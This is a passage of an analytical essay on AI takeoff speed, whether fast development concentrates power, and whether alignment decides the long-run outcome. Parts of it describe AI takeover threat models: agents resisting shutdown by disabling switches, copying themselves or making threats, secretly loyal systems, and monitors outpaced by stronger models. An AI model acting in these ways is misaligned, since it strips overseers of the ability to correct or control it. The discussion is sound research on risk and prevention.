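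The share of research work that AI does also differs from how much AI speeds research up. If the 26% covers tasks that used to take 26% of everybody's time, and AI now does them instantly, the other 74% still takes as long as before, so research goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's report in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. But if the share reaches 90%, the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up, so the figures for 2027 may matter much more than those for 2026.

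Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough yet for AI progress to keep speeding up with no growth in staff or chips. They multiply r by how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and then by how strongly AI capability responds to better software. Progress keeps speeding up if the product exceeds 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and put the response of capability to software at about 6.5 on that scale. With r at 1, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

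They then estimated how much each point has raised engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, especially as they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point.

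The gap between 9% and 15% is narrower than it looks, though. The 9% is an average over 16 points. If productivity had doubled over the first 11 and doubled again over the last 5, each of the last 5 would have been worth about 15%, which is the threshold. And if r were 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold would drop to about 7%, below even the average. The calculation shows that existing data give no sign of a self-sustaining acceleration, but it can't show that one is far off. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill similarly don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

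In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam, a technologist who has long doubted the intelligence explosion, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This need not conflict with Anthropic's dramatic figures. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat humans given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but often fail at complicated debugging. AI could therefore speed up the narrow task of making algorithms more efficient well before it got much better at messier work. That alone would not be takeoff as Cotton-Barratt and Ord define it, which requires AI to pull ahead in almost all areas.

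In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others warned governments that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They argue that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more because AI systems can be copied. In the summary GovAI published, they say preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback from AI speeding up AI research could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks.

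Their policy paper draws on company figures, benchmark trends and other people's models, so it isn't independent confirmation of those figures. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, they acknowledge that limited hardware, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. The paper matters partly because people running AI research at leading companies signed it. They now take fast takeoff seriously enough to ask governments to prepare, though some of them also have a commercial interest in people believing that their systems are about to become very powerful.

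### Forecasts

Most recent forecasts are about automated research or faster progress, and don't directly estimate how long takeoff would last. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) writes that he reluctantly believes AI research will be automated from end to end. He gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. In *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, a Korean news story, 정 (2026) reports the September paper's view that within two years AI could take over most complicated research projects that now need months of human work.

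In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. Effective computing power counts both more chips and better algorithms. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. These forecasts are more closely related to takeoff speed than Clark's is, but they predate the 2026 evidence. They also cover only the period to 2029, whereas the fast-takeoff premise is about what happens when AI reaches human level, whenever that is.

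Even if Clark is right about 2028, takeoff could be slow, because an AI that can build its successor might take a year to train one that is only slightly better. But automated AI research could arrive some time before human-level AI in general, because it needs only the abilities used in research. Progress might then already be accelerating when takeoff officially begins, and takeoff would be shorter than a calculation based on today's pace suggests.

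### Older reasons for doubt

Vinding doubted an intelligence explosion well before any of these data existed, relying partly on an argument that Naam made in 2010. Naam observed that self-improving superhuman systems are already all around us. Intel used huge teams of people and computers to design faster chips, which then helped the teams design the next ones. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger, and so did Google's. Naam concluded that positive feedback doesn't always lead to runaway growth, because other forces slow it.

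This is right, and it is consistent with the feedback model, in which a loop exists whenever r is above zero but growth accelerates only if r exceeds 1. But the comparison has become weaker as a prediction about AI. Intel's computers made its engineers more productive without replacing them, and the company could not copy an experienced engineer. An AI company that has Claude leading a quarter of its research can run more copies of Claude. How much progress those copies add is an open question that Intel's history doesn't answer.

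Vinding added that human programmers are probably not the main limit on progress. Even with a million times as many agents writing software, he argued, hardware and energy would soon become the limits, and further progress would again depend on growing the whole economy. Much of this argument still holds given the 2026 evidence. If about 90% of a lab's research computing power goes to experiments, a shortage of chips is a serious obstacle.

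But he probably underrated how much existing chips can do with better software. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Researchers found those improvements while their supply of chips was growing quickly, so nobody knows how many they would have found with a fixed supply. Even so, a reduction that large makes it hard to argue that software can't advance until the rest of the economy does.

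Vinding also thought that trends in hardware and economic growth were evidence against sudden change. The economic evidence still supports him. In a recent survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, and on average they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. This is a good reason to doubt an imminent explosion in world output, but a weaker reason to doubt a fast takeoff by duration, because AI could improve enormously inside a few laboratories before most firms had worked out how to use it.

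In his remaining argument, Vinding disputes the common claim that advanced AI will exceed us as far as we exceed chimpanzees. He replies that humans have symbolic language and cumulative science while chimpanzees have neither, and that the step from having neither to having both can't be repeated. We already have physics that predicts the motion of planets, he argues, and a more intelligent mind could only refine it. The events of 2026 have little bearing on this. If he is right, AI may never become incomprehensible to us, but a million AIs doing research tirelessly at many times human speed could still leave us far behind.

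### How likely a fast takeoff is

In *When AI Builds AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found no expert consensus on whether greater use of AI in AI research is more likely to speed up progress or let it plateau. It also warned that new data may not settle the question, because people with different assumptions about how research works can interpret the same data differently. For example, a lab that doubles its output of code might be starting to accelerate, or it might be about to run out of chips for testing that code.

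If takeoff happens, the chance that it lasts less than a year seems defensible anywhere between about 5% and 50%, a range based on judgement rather than a model. An estimate below 5% requires confidence that experiments, data or slow training rounds will hold back systems that nobody has built yet. Going above 50% means expecting bottlenecks to be overcome and each round of improvement to be either very short or very large, although the best available calculation puts today's feedback below the level needed to sustain itself. The 70% assigned to each premise in the opening arithmetic looks too high for this one, though a low probability wouldn't by itself make it a mistake to prepare for fast takeoff.

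A good part of the remaining probability should go to takeoffs of one to five years. These are slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, but many legislatures would need that long to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. Someone who gives a 15% chance to fast takeoff and a 40% chance to a takeoff of one to five years is giving a 55% chance that takeoff will last no more than five years.

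Better data could narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. They would also like labs to give a more capable model to some researchers and not others, to test how much it speeds up research. If each new model kept adding more to research productivity than the last, and software progress sped up on a fixed supply of chips, a figure near the top of the range would be easier to defend. The sceptics would have a much stronger case if Claude came to lead 80% of Anthropic's research and progress still barely sped up.

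## Whether fast development means concentrated power

Vinding points out that a fast takeoff could still leave power widely spread, so the argument also depends on the assumption that a fast takeoff would concentrate power in one or a few AI systems.

Development is concentrated when one or a few projects make most of the gains in capability and keep them. It is distributed when many projects advance together because they trade with, copy or steal from one another. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate every rival. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the term to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

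The number of companies can be a misleading measure of how concentrated power is. If ten thousand firms rent the same model from one developer, their decisions all rely on one design with one set of flaws. Three laboratories that are level with one another but far ahead of everyone else would satisfy the premise, which allows for a few powerful systems, even though none would have a decisive strategic advantage.

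### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects two exchanges about concentration between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, one on a shared blog in late 2008 and one in person in 2011. Hanson said the real sticking point was "locality", meaning whether one project could race far ahead of all the others. Speed was less of a disagreement, since Hanson thought past trends gave reason to watch for a change, some time in the next century, that would make the world economy grow a hundred or a thousand times faster.

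Yudkowsky thought fast AI development could concentrate power in a single project. An AI that was good enough at AI research would rewrite its own code, and each improvement would help it find the next. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, quotes a definition in which he expected this to take weeks or hours rather than years. He also said that a version lasting two years would be enough for his argument. The gains would stay inside the project because AIs with different designs would struggle to share them. If two AIs saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own internal concept of it, so one would have difficulty using what the other went on to learn about apples. An AI could change its own code much more easily than it could package the change for an AI with a different design. He thought AIs clever enough to overcome this problem would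 also be clever enough to do their own AI theory, and that takeoff would already have started by then.

Hanson replied by imagining a company called UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and used its own tools to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* similarly describes today's technology giants as modest contributors to a world economy they depend on entirely.

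The two also disagreed about whether firms can keep their innovations secret. Hanson said that firms try and mostly fail, and that a team with thirty ideas its rivals lack will usually find that the rivals have thirty of their own. Yudkowsky answered that the US National Security Agency keeps its secrets, and that firms could too if they were willing to spend more.

Leaks matter a lot to whether one project can pull ahead. Suppose a project does 5% of the world's AI research. If everybody shares results and the project's AI doubles its output, total research rises by only 5%, and its rivals benefit as much as it does. If the project cuts itself off, doubling its output doubles its own rate of progress, but it loses the other 95% of the world's research. It would have to become 19 times as productive to match everyone else combined. A project that could read its rivals' work while hiding its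 own could pull ahead well before its productivity had risen 19-fold.

Hanson also doubted that there were enough big insights to find. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he called nowhere near enough. He was comparing this with the combined capacity of humanity, which is roughly ten billion times that of one person, or about 33 doublings. Yudkowsky thought that an improvement of a hundredfold to a millionfold beyond the critical point would let an AI build advanced nanotechnology, which would then provide the remaining gains.

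The starting point now looks different from the small, unnoticed project that both men discussed. A company that could run a million copies of a human-level AI researcher would, by Hanson's yardstick, have made 20 of the 33 doublings before takeoff began. But it would also need enormous data centres, which rivals and governments would find hard to miss.

### How the predictions have fared

Hanson described a future in which many developers with real customers used similar designs, shared a lot of content and improved their systems mostly by adding more content. This is a fair description of the AI industry today. Most leading language models are variants of one design, the transformer, and developers routinely train one model on text that another has produced. Text is the common language that Yudkowsky thought different AIs would lack. Hanson also told him that an AI would have to "inherit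 big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and language models do this by training on an enormous amount of human writing.

Hanson thought it was "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could create human-level intelligence. He had more sympathy for Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand. Language models, which learn from largely raw text, have come much closer to human-level intelligence than Cyc did.

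Yudkowsky was right that a system able to replace a human in one difficult job could also learn many others. Models that write code also translate, summarise and answer medical questions. But he wrongly expected a well-designed mind to do more than a human while using less data and computation, so that a small team could build one. Leading models have required vast amounts of both.

He also named things that should not happen if he was right. One was an AI improving only smoothly as programmers pushed it from roughly human level to somewhat beyond the cleverest humans. This remains untested. He thought it possible but unlikely that researchers would push an AI smoothly as far as average human ability, and said this would count against his view to some degree. AI progress over the last few years has looked much like this smooth improvement.

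People disagree about whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's predictions have held up better, partly because they disagree about what was predicted. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objected that it attributes to Hanson predictions he would not have accepted. Hanson seems to have had the better picture of how an AI industry would develop while humans did most of the research. But Yudkowsky's mechanism starts when AI does most of the research, so events before then can't show that he was wrong.

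### How lead time and growth rate combine

At the 2011 debate, an audience member asked whether a faster rise from a tenth to ten times human ability would make it more likely that one project pulled ahead. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that it would, as long as nothing else sped up. Hanson stressed that condition, noting that a year is a long time if the world economy is doubling every month.

If the runner-up follows the same path as the leader but L months behind, and capability doubles every D months, the leader is

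2^(L/D)

times as capable. A three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable when capability doubles every year, which a rival could probably offset with more money or better staff. When capability doubles every month, the same three months make the leader eight times as capable. If it doubled every week, the factor would be about 8,000. A takeoff that took two months from start to finish would be over before the runner-up had begun its own.

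Even a slower takeoff might give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage. According to a reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought growth would probably accelerate once machines reached a certain point, which makes such an advantage more likely without a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo defends a similar view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He argues that if AI speeds up technology 10 times, a three-year lead could be decisive, and if it speeds it up 100 times, a lead of about four months could be. Either lead would be worth about thirty years of progress at the old pace. He is responding to the view that AI will develop like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many projects, and that coalitions will form against any project that gets ahead.

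His argument fails if AI also speeds up leaks tenfold or more, because faster development widens the gap only if copying doesn't speed up as much. Suppose rivals need three months to copy the leader because their engineers have to work out what it did. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, the lead shrinks to about nine days. With capability doubling monthly, the leader would then be about 1.2 times as capable as the runner-up, the same as with a three-month lead and yearly doubling.

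The largest AI companies now tend to match one another's models within months, and open models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed ones. This is good evidence that secrets leak and that several companies have the money and talent to compete. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a fast takeoff, because a gap of a few months matters little at today's pace but would matter far more if capability doubled every month.

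Fast development might also change what companies release. They currently sell access to their best models, so rivals can study them and train on their output. A company that believed its AI was about to outpace everybody else's could keep the next model for internal research, and public comparisons would then miss the most important system. But competitors and several governments would have far stronger reasons to steal that model. And if chips limit research more than ideas do, a company with a much better algorithm but an ordinary supply of chips might not get very far ahead.

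### From a technical lead to dominance

A large lead in AI does not by itself give its owner power over everyone else. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, so an attacker would normally have needed three to five times as many troops. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers at best, but it won the ground war in a hundred hours. If superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a short period, its owner might have the same advantage over every other country.

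But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In notes on an interview about AI and nuclear deterrence, Luisa Rodriguez describes command bunkers 700 metres underground that an AI could not help anyone destroy. The digital networks connecting leaders to their weapons are more vulnerable, so a cyber attack may be the most likely way to prevent retaliation. Still, a country with 200 warheads would have ten left after losing 95% of them in a first strike. Rodriguez still takes fast takeoff seriously, because it might leave adversaries too little time to adapt.

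A leader might gain power without fighting. It could earn enough to buy out its competitors, or governments could come to depend on it. But these routes take time, and rivals who notice the leader can use that time to respond. When Yudkowsky said that a two-year takeoff would be enough for his argument, Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping something secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

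If takeoff lasts only days to months, one or a few projects will probably end up far ahead of everyone else, since most developers already trail the leaders by more than that. The 70% used for each premise in the opening arithmetic is therefore reasonable here. The chance that a single project dominates all the others looks lower, probably below half, because it also requires the leader to keep its lead over its closest rivals and nuclear-armed governments to give way. Vinding agrees with Hanson that distributed growth is considerably more likely than concentrated growth, but he is considering fast AI development in general, which could include growth over several years. His view is more plausible for growth at that pace than for a takeoff that lasts a few weeks.

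Distributed development would not by itself make humans safe. Yudkowsky argued that even if AIs shared all their improvements, biological brains could not use them, so humans would fall behind all the AIs. Hanson thought the AIs would leave humans alone in order to protect the property rights and other institutions that kept peace among the AIs.

### Influencing one system or many

Concentrated scenarios might deserve priority even if they are less likely than distributed ones, because influencing a single dominant system could achieve more. Vinding objects that people would first have to guess which system will win, so the size of this advantage depends on how well they can guess.

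Imagine five developers that are equally likely to win, with exactly one of them ending up dominant. Work that affects only one developer raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points if that developer wins, and does nothing otherwise. Its expected benefit is

1/5 × 10 = 2 percentage points,

or a fifth of its face value. Now compare a norm that reaches all five, such as an agreement to let outsiders test any new system before its developer puts it to use. The norm does more good if it adds more than 2 points whoever wins, so it only has to be more than a fifth as strong as the targeted work. If it adds 3 points, it is the better choice.

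How strong the norm must be depends on how well people can predict the winner. If one developer had a 50% chance of winning, targeted work there would be worth 5 points, and the norm would have to be more than half as strong. Waiting until the field had narrowed would make the winner easier to predict, but a fast takeoff might leave little time to act on the prediction.

Concentration alone doesn't make targeted work more valuable. Suppose all five developers survive, each with a fifth of the power, and influence is proportional to power. Work on one of them then certainly has a fifth of its full effect, instead of a one-in-five chance of its full effect. The expected benefit is 2 points either way. Concentration therefore favours targeted work only if the people choosing the target can do better than chance at predicting which developer will win. The assumption of proportional influence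 could fail in either direction, since one dangerous system might do terrible damage despite four good ones, or the four might be able to restrain it.

Vinding suggests that institutions and social values could influence many agents at once in a distributed world. He doesn't estimate how strong that influence would be. An unenforced norm might add less than 2 points even if all five developers had signed it.

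The best reply to Vinding's objection is that technical research can reach every developer too. A researcher who finds a reliable test for hidden goals can publish it, and then doesn't have to guess which developer will win. This weakens the objection considerably, because it then applies only to research that stays inside one company or works on only one company's design. If leading systems continue to resemble one another as closely as they do now, many methods should work across them.

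Publishing a method doesn't ensure that the winner will use it, however. If a method is worth 10 points when the winner uses it, and the winner is 60% likely to do so, its expected value is 6 points, twice that of the norm worth 3. At 20%, its expected value is only 2 points, no more than the work confined to one developer. Even wide adoption may not help, because the winner may not be typical. If four of five developers spend an extra six months on safety tests and the fifth skips them, the fifth may well win.

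It therefore matters a great deal how much extra time, money and computing power it takes to build an AI that does a task safely rather than unsafely. Byrnes calls this the "alignment tax" in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* A low tax helps careful developers win the race if there is a single winner, and makes all developers more likely to accept the tax if many are powerful. He thinks they might all accept 1% more training time, since they want to keep control of their systems and avoid lawsuits, but that asking for a hundred times the computing power and three more years of tests is much less promising. JP Addison, who started the discussion, doubted that a trillion-dollar company would give up even 10% of its budget without a lot of public pressure.

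The size of a developer's lead also limits how much safety testing it can do without falling behind. A company three months ahead can run two months of tests and still be first. If the tests take six months, it has to give up its lead or skip some of them, unless its competitors have to run them too. An enforced norm could therefore make a big difference to whether developers use a good but slow safety method.

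Byrnes warns that even after somebody works out the best practices, it could take years or decades for all the relevant developers to agree that following them is in their own interest. A takeoff of a few months would leave no time for that, so developers would have to be following the practices, or at least have agreed to, before takeoff began.

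## Whether alignment decides the outcome

How quickly developers adopt safety methods matters only if a lot depends on whether the winning AI systems are aligned. The argument for research on fast takeoff includes the stronger claim that alignment will decide how the future turns out. Successful alignment would still leave a great deal undecided, although the claim is understandable because a failure could ruin almost everything else people achieve.

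### Why alignment seems to come first

If AI systems hold most of the power, the future will mostly reflect the goals those systems pursue. A socialist and a libertarian may disagree about who should own the wealth that AI creates, but both will be disappointed if the systems pursue a goal that nobody chose. Alignment therefore seems to come before every other question about an AI future, because people's values will shape that future only if AI does what somebody intends.

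*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the usual worry about AI takeover to two ideas in Bostrom's work. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence and its final goals are independent, so a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and protect themselves, which generalises Omohundro's point about the chess robot. Such a system would not be hostile to people, but they could get in the way of its goals.

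People usually respond to a machine's mistake by switching it off and fixing it, but a fast takeoff would give them little time to notice the mistake. It would also weaken what Forethought considers the most viable ways to prevent an AI takeover. These use weaker AI that people already trust to keep stronger AI in check, for example by watching its behaviour or hardening important systems against attack. Suppose researchers need a month to test a model before they trust it to monitor others. If capability doubles every year, the newest model will be about 6% more capable than its monitor, but if capability doubles every week, it will be about 20 times as capable.

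### Whether failures would be lasting

This argument assumes that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning that it will choose actions to bring about some outcome and try others if those fail. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley notes that labs are training agents to do this, which is a good reason to expect it. He adds that such training might also lead agents to take intermediate steps that nobody wants, such as preventing their own shutdown.

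However, an agent can pursue a goal within a task and have no aims beyond it. An agent that books flights might try a second airline when the first is full, but it would gain nothing by seizing a power station. The danger grows with the length of the task. An agent told to keep a company profitable for ten years has a reason to avoid being switched off during that time. Customers will probably pay well for agents that can handle long tasks, so goal-directed AI seems likely, but it is much less clear how far its goals will extend.

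A goal-directed system might also have roughly the right goals. Forethought suggests that the present way of building AI could be unusually safe, because models first learn from human writing and so understand human values before developers train them to act on those values. It would be much harder to teach human values to a system that had learned only by playing a strategy game such as StarCraft. This is a reason for optimism, but a limited one, because a system can understand human values without sharing them.

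The argument also assumes that people could not correct a serious failure. Thornley's journal article *The shutdown problem* lists ways an agent might stop people from switching it off. It could disable the switch, copy itself to new servers, block access to its power source or make threats. Many goals would give it a reason to do so because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out, it could not achieve them once switched off.

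Many goals would lead an AI to do harm if it could escape human control, but not all would. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes agents whose goal is their own shutdown. If such an agent worked out how to escape human control, it would turn itself off instead of doing harm. However, it might manipulate people into switching it off, perhaps by threatening to cause damage unless they did. Goldstein considers this problem less serious than it looks. Developers would still have to give the agent this goal and make sure it had no stronger one, which is itself an alignment problem, though possibly an easier one.

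Bales also points out, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, that most writing on AI takeover argues only that AI systems might seize vast power. It takes a further argument to show that humans would lose theirs as a result. A system that controlled most of the world's computers might still need people to run the power stations, and those people could bargain with it. They would have less to bargain with once robots could do their jobs.

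If takeoff is fast and leaves a few systems far ahead of everyone else, a serious alignment failure would probably be disastrous and very hard to reverse. A 70% probability for that claim is reasonable and may even be low. But for alignment to decide the outcome, aligned AI would also have to lead to a good future, and that is much easier to doubt.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

An aligned system does what its developers intend, even if they intend something terrible. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power.

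Anyone attempting a coup today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes this dependence as one of the things that keep governments connected to human values, because a government that mistreats the people its forces come from risks losing those forces. AI soldiers and officials would remove that restraint, since a general with an obedient army of machines would have to persuade almost nobody. A developer might also train a system to be secretly loyal to one executive while it appeared to serve its customers, so that nobody outside the plot knew there was anything to resist.

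Better alignment makes such a coup easier, because the plotters are less likely to lose control of their own AI systems. A fast takeoff also makes it easier, because the leaders of one company could gain control of systems far stronger than the government's before courts or legislators could respond. One contributor to Forethought's note considered a future in which the United States came to dominate, and guessed that the risk of a coup there would be about 22% if AI research were fully automated by 2027 and about 7% if that happened by 2045, partly because takeoff would probably be slower in the later case and the world might be better prepared. Forethought presents these figures as rough.

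The main objection is that developers could align AI with the law, so that it refused to help with a coup. This would be a good defence against a general who had bought the system, but a weaker one against the people who trained it, because they could train another version without the refusal.

They would be taking a large risk, though. A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* observes that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and couldn't easily use other humans to control it at the same time. A misaligned system could keep the power for itself. Preventing coups would therefore also remove one route to AI takeover.

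### Losing influence through competition

Coups and AI takeovers are sudden. Kasirzadeh defines *decisive* AI risk as the danger of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under *accumulative* AI risk, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake news has made public debate nearly impossible, governments spy on everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments too busy with their own crises to cooperate drift into wars. Some of the AI systems malfunction, but many do what their users ask, including those used for spying and propaganda.

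One objection to this picture is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but it doesn't show that it would be permanent. World output fell in 2020 but had passed its earlier level by the end of 2021. Kasirzadeh also recommends giving accumulative risks as much research attention as decisive ones. Her argument shows that both deserve some attention, but justifying an equal division would require evidence about what research on each could achieve.

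Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose influence without any collapse. People influence economies and governments partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because economies and governments need their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. A state funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. States funded by oil revenue have less reason to listen to their citizens, and a state funded by the profits of AI companies might have even less.

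Competition could cause humanity to lose control even if every AI system obeyed its owner. A shipping company whose managers approve each change of route could lose contracts to a rival whose AI reroutes ships within seconds. The company would then have to hand the same decisions to AI or close. Armies and government offices would face similar pressure from foreign rivals. Humanity could lose control this way without anyone wanting it to, and the economy might grow quickly in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, and a worse one, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

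The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If wages disappear, a government could pay everybody an income, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

This process doesn't need a sudden jump in capability, so it could happen in a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff would give people less time to learn how to deal with new dangers such as very persuasive propaganda. But a slow takeoff wouldn't by itself keep people safe if companies and governments find each step of the process worthwhile. Research that prepares only for fast takeoff would do little about this process.

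In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson disputes how much of this could happen with aligned AI. He argues that the most convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans, and he finds the paths without power-seeking AI much less worrying. There are good reasons to agree. Someone with a truly aligned assistant could ask it whether a new law would leave ordinary people powerless, and could have it invest their savings as skilfully as any AI-run fund.

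Good advice wouldn't solve the shipping company's problem, however, because its managers might understand where competition was leading and still lose their customers if they alone refused to automate. Ownership might not be enough either, because property rights depend on a state to enforce them. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, someone who lives entirely on investments can't earn more if she loses them. Aligned AI would make gradual disempowerment less likely, but people would still need some way to act together.

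Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group model only the feedback that makes matters worse. In his view they leave out conflict and organised resistance, so in their accounts society slides towards disaster almost unopposed. This is a little unfair. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, although in her account this only leads to more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics, and that AI could help states predict and suppress unrest.

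But the power to suppress unrest comes late in the process. While companies still need workers, a strike can hurt them, so resistance that begins early could work. Jedlička is right that this makes a smooth decline less likely, particularly in a slow takeoff, when people would have longer to organise. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause the run that ruins it.

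### Fixing poor values too early

Aligned AI could also preserve a mistake. Forethought includes premature lock-in among the dangers that would remain without an AI takeover. People might hand power to AI systems with hastily chosen values, or use technology to stop themselves and their descendants from seriously considering other values. If the governments of 1800 could have made their values permanent, nearly all would have denied women the vote forever, and most would have thought this was right.

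A fast takeoff makes this more likely because it leaves less time to think about what to lock in. A government with three months to decide what its AI should protect would probably write down what it already believed.

People don't have to lock in any values. They could tell aligned AI to keep their options open, and it could help them think more carefully than they ever have. This is plausible if those in charge feel secure enough to wait. If they fear that a rival will lock in its values first, they may prefer to lock in their own, even if flawed. A rapid race would give them good reason for that fear.

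### Mistreating digital minds

AI systems themselves might be victims, although discussions of alignment usually consider only harm to people. Gloor leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. If some AI systems can suffer, their owners could cause suffering on an enormous scale even if the systems do exactly the work asked of them.

Brain emulations make the danger easiest to imagine. Gloor describes how a team of emulated scientists could be a hundred copies of the best researchers, running at high speed. Their employer could reset them to a well-rested state instead of letting them sleep. If the copies have experiences like ours, each might work until exhausted, lose all memory of it and start again. Alignment would not prevent this. Developers might train their systems not to complain, which would remove the clearest sign that something was wrong.

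In a fast takeoff, the number of such minds could grow from a few to billions before any court had considered whether they had rights. A slow takeoff would allow more time for research and legislation, but also more time for industries to become dependent on cheap digital labour and lobby against change.

The main objection is that nobody knows whether digital systems can feel anything. If they can't, they can't be mistreated, and even if they can, developers might be able to build systems that enjoy their work. This uncertainty makes the problem hard to measure, but it could still be large. A 1% chance that a million overworked copies can suffer amounts to 10,000 suffering minds in expectation. For altruists who care most about preventing suffering, as Vinding does, this could matter more than who ends up in power.

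### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Alignment could be necessary for a good future without being the best thing to work on, just as a town that needs its fire brigade may still gain more from hiring a librarian than another firefighter. Avoiding a permanent dictatorship may be just as necessary as avoiding an AI takeover, so necessity alone isn't enough to decide which to work on.

Forethought separates two ways of improving the long-run future. *Takeover impact* is the value gained by making AI takeover less likely. *Trajectory impact* is the value gained by making the future better if no AI takeover happens. If an AI takeover would leave a future worth nothing, the expected value of the future is

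V = p × v

where p is the chance of avoiding takeover and v is the value of the future without a takeover, as a share of the best possible future.

Suppose p is 0.7 and v is 0.3, so that V is 0.21. The figure for v may seem gloomy, but it is slightly above Forethought's own rough estimates, which run from about 0.04 to 0.27 depending on the estimator and on when AI research is automated. Raising p by five percentage points gives

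0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225,

a gain of 0.015. Raising v by five points gives

0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245,

a gain of 0.035, or more than twice as much.

The difference arises because the benefit of reducing takeover risk depends on how good the future would be without a takeover, while the benefit of improving that future depends on how likely it is that no takeover happens. Even if alignment research removed the risk of takeover entirely, V would rise only from 0.21 to 0.3. Somebody who expects takeover to be likely and the future to be good without it should reach the opposite conclusion. With p at 0.3 and v at 0.7, raising p by five points adds 0.035 to V, while raising v by five points adds only 0.015. Many disagreements about whether alignment should come first may be due to different estimates of p and v.

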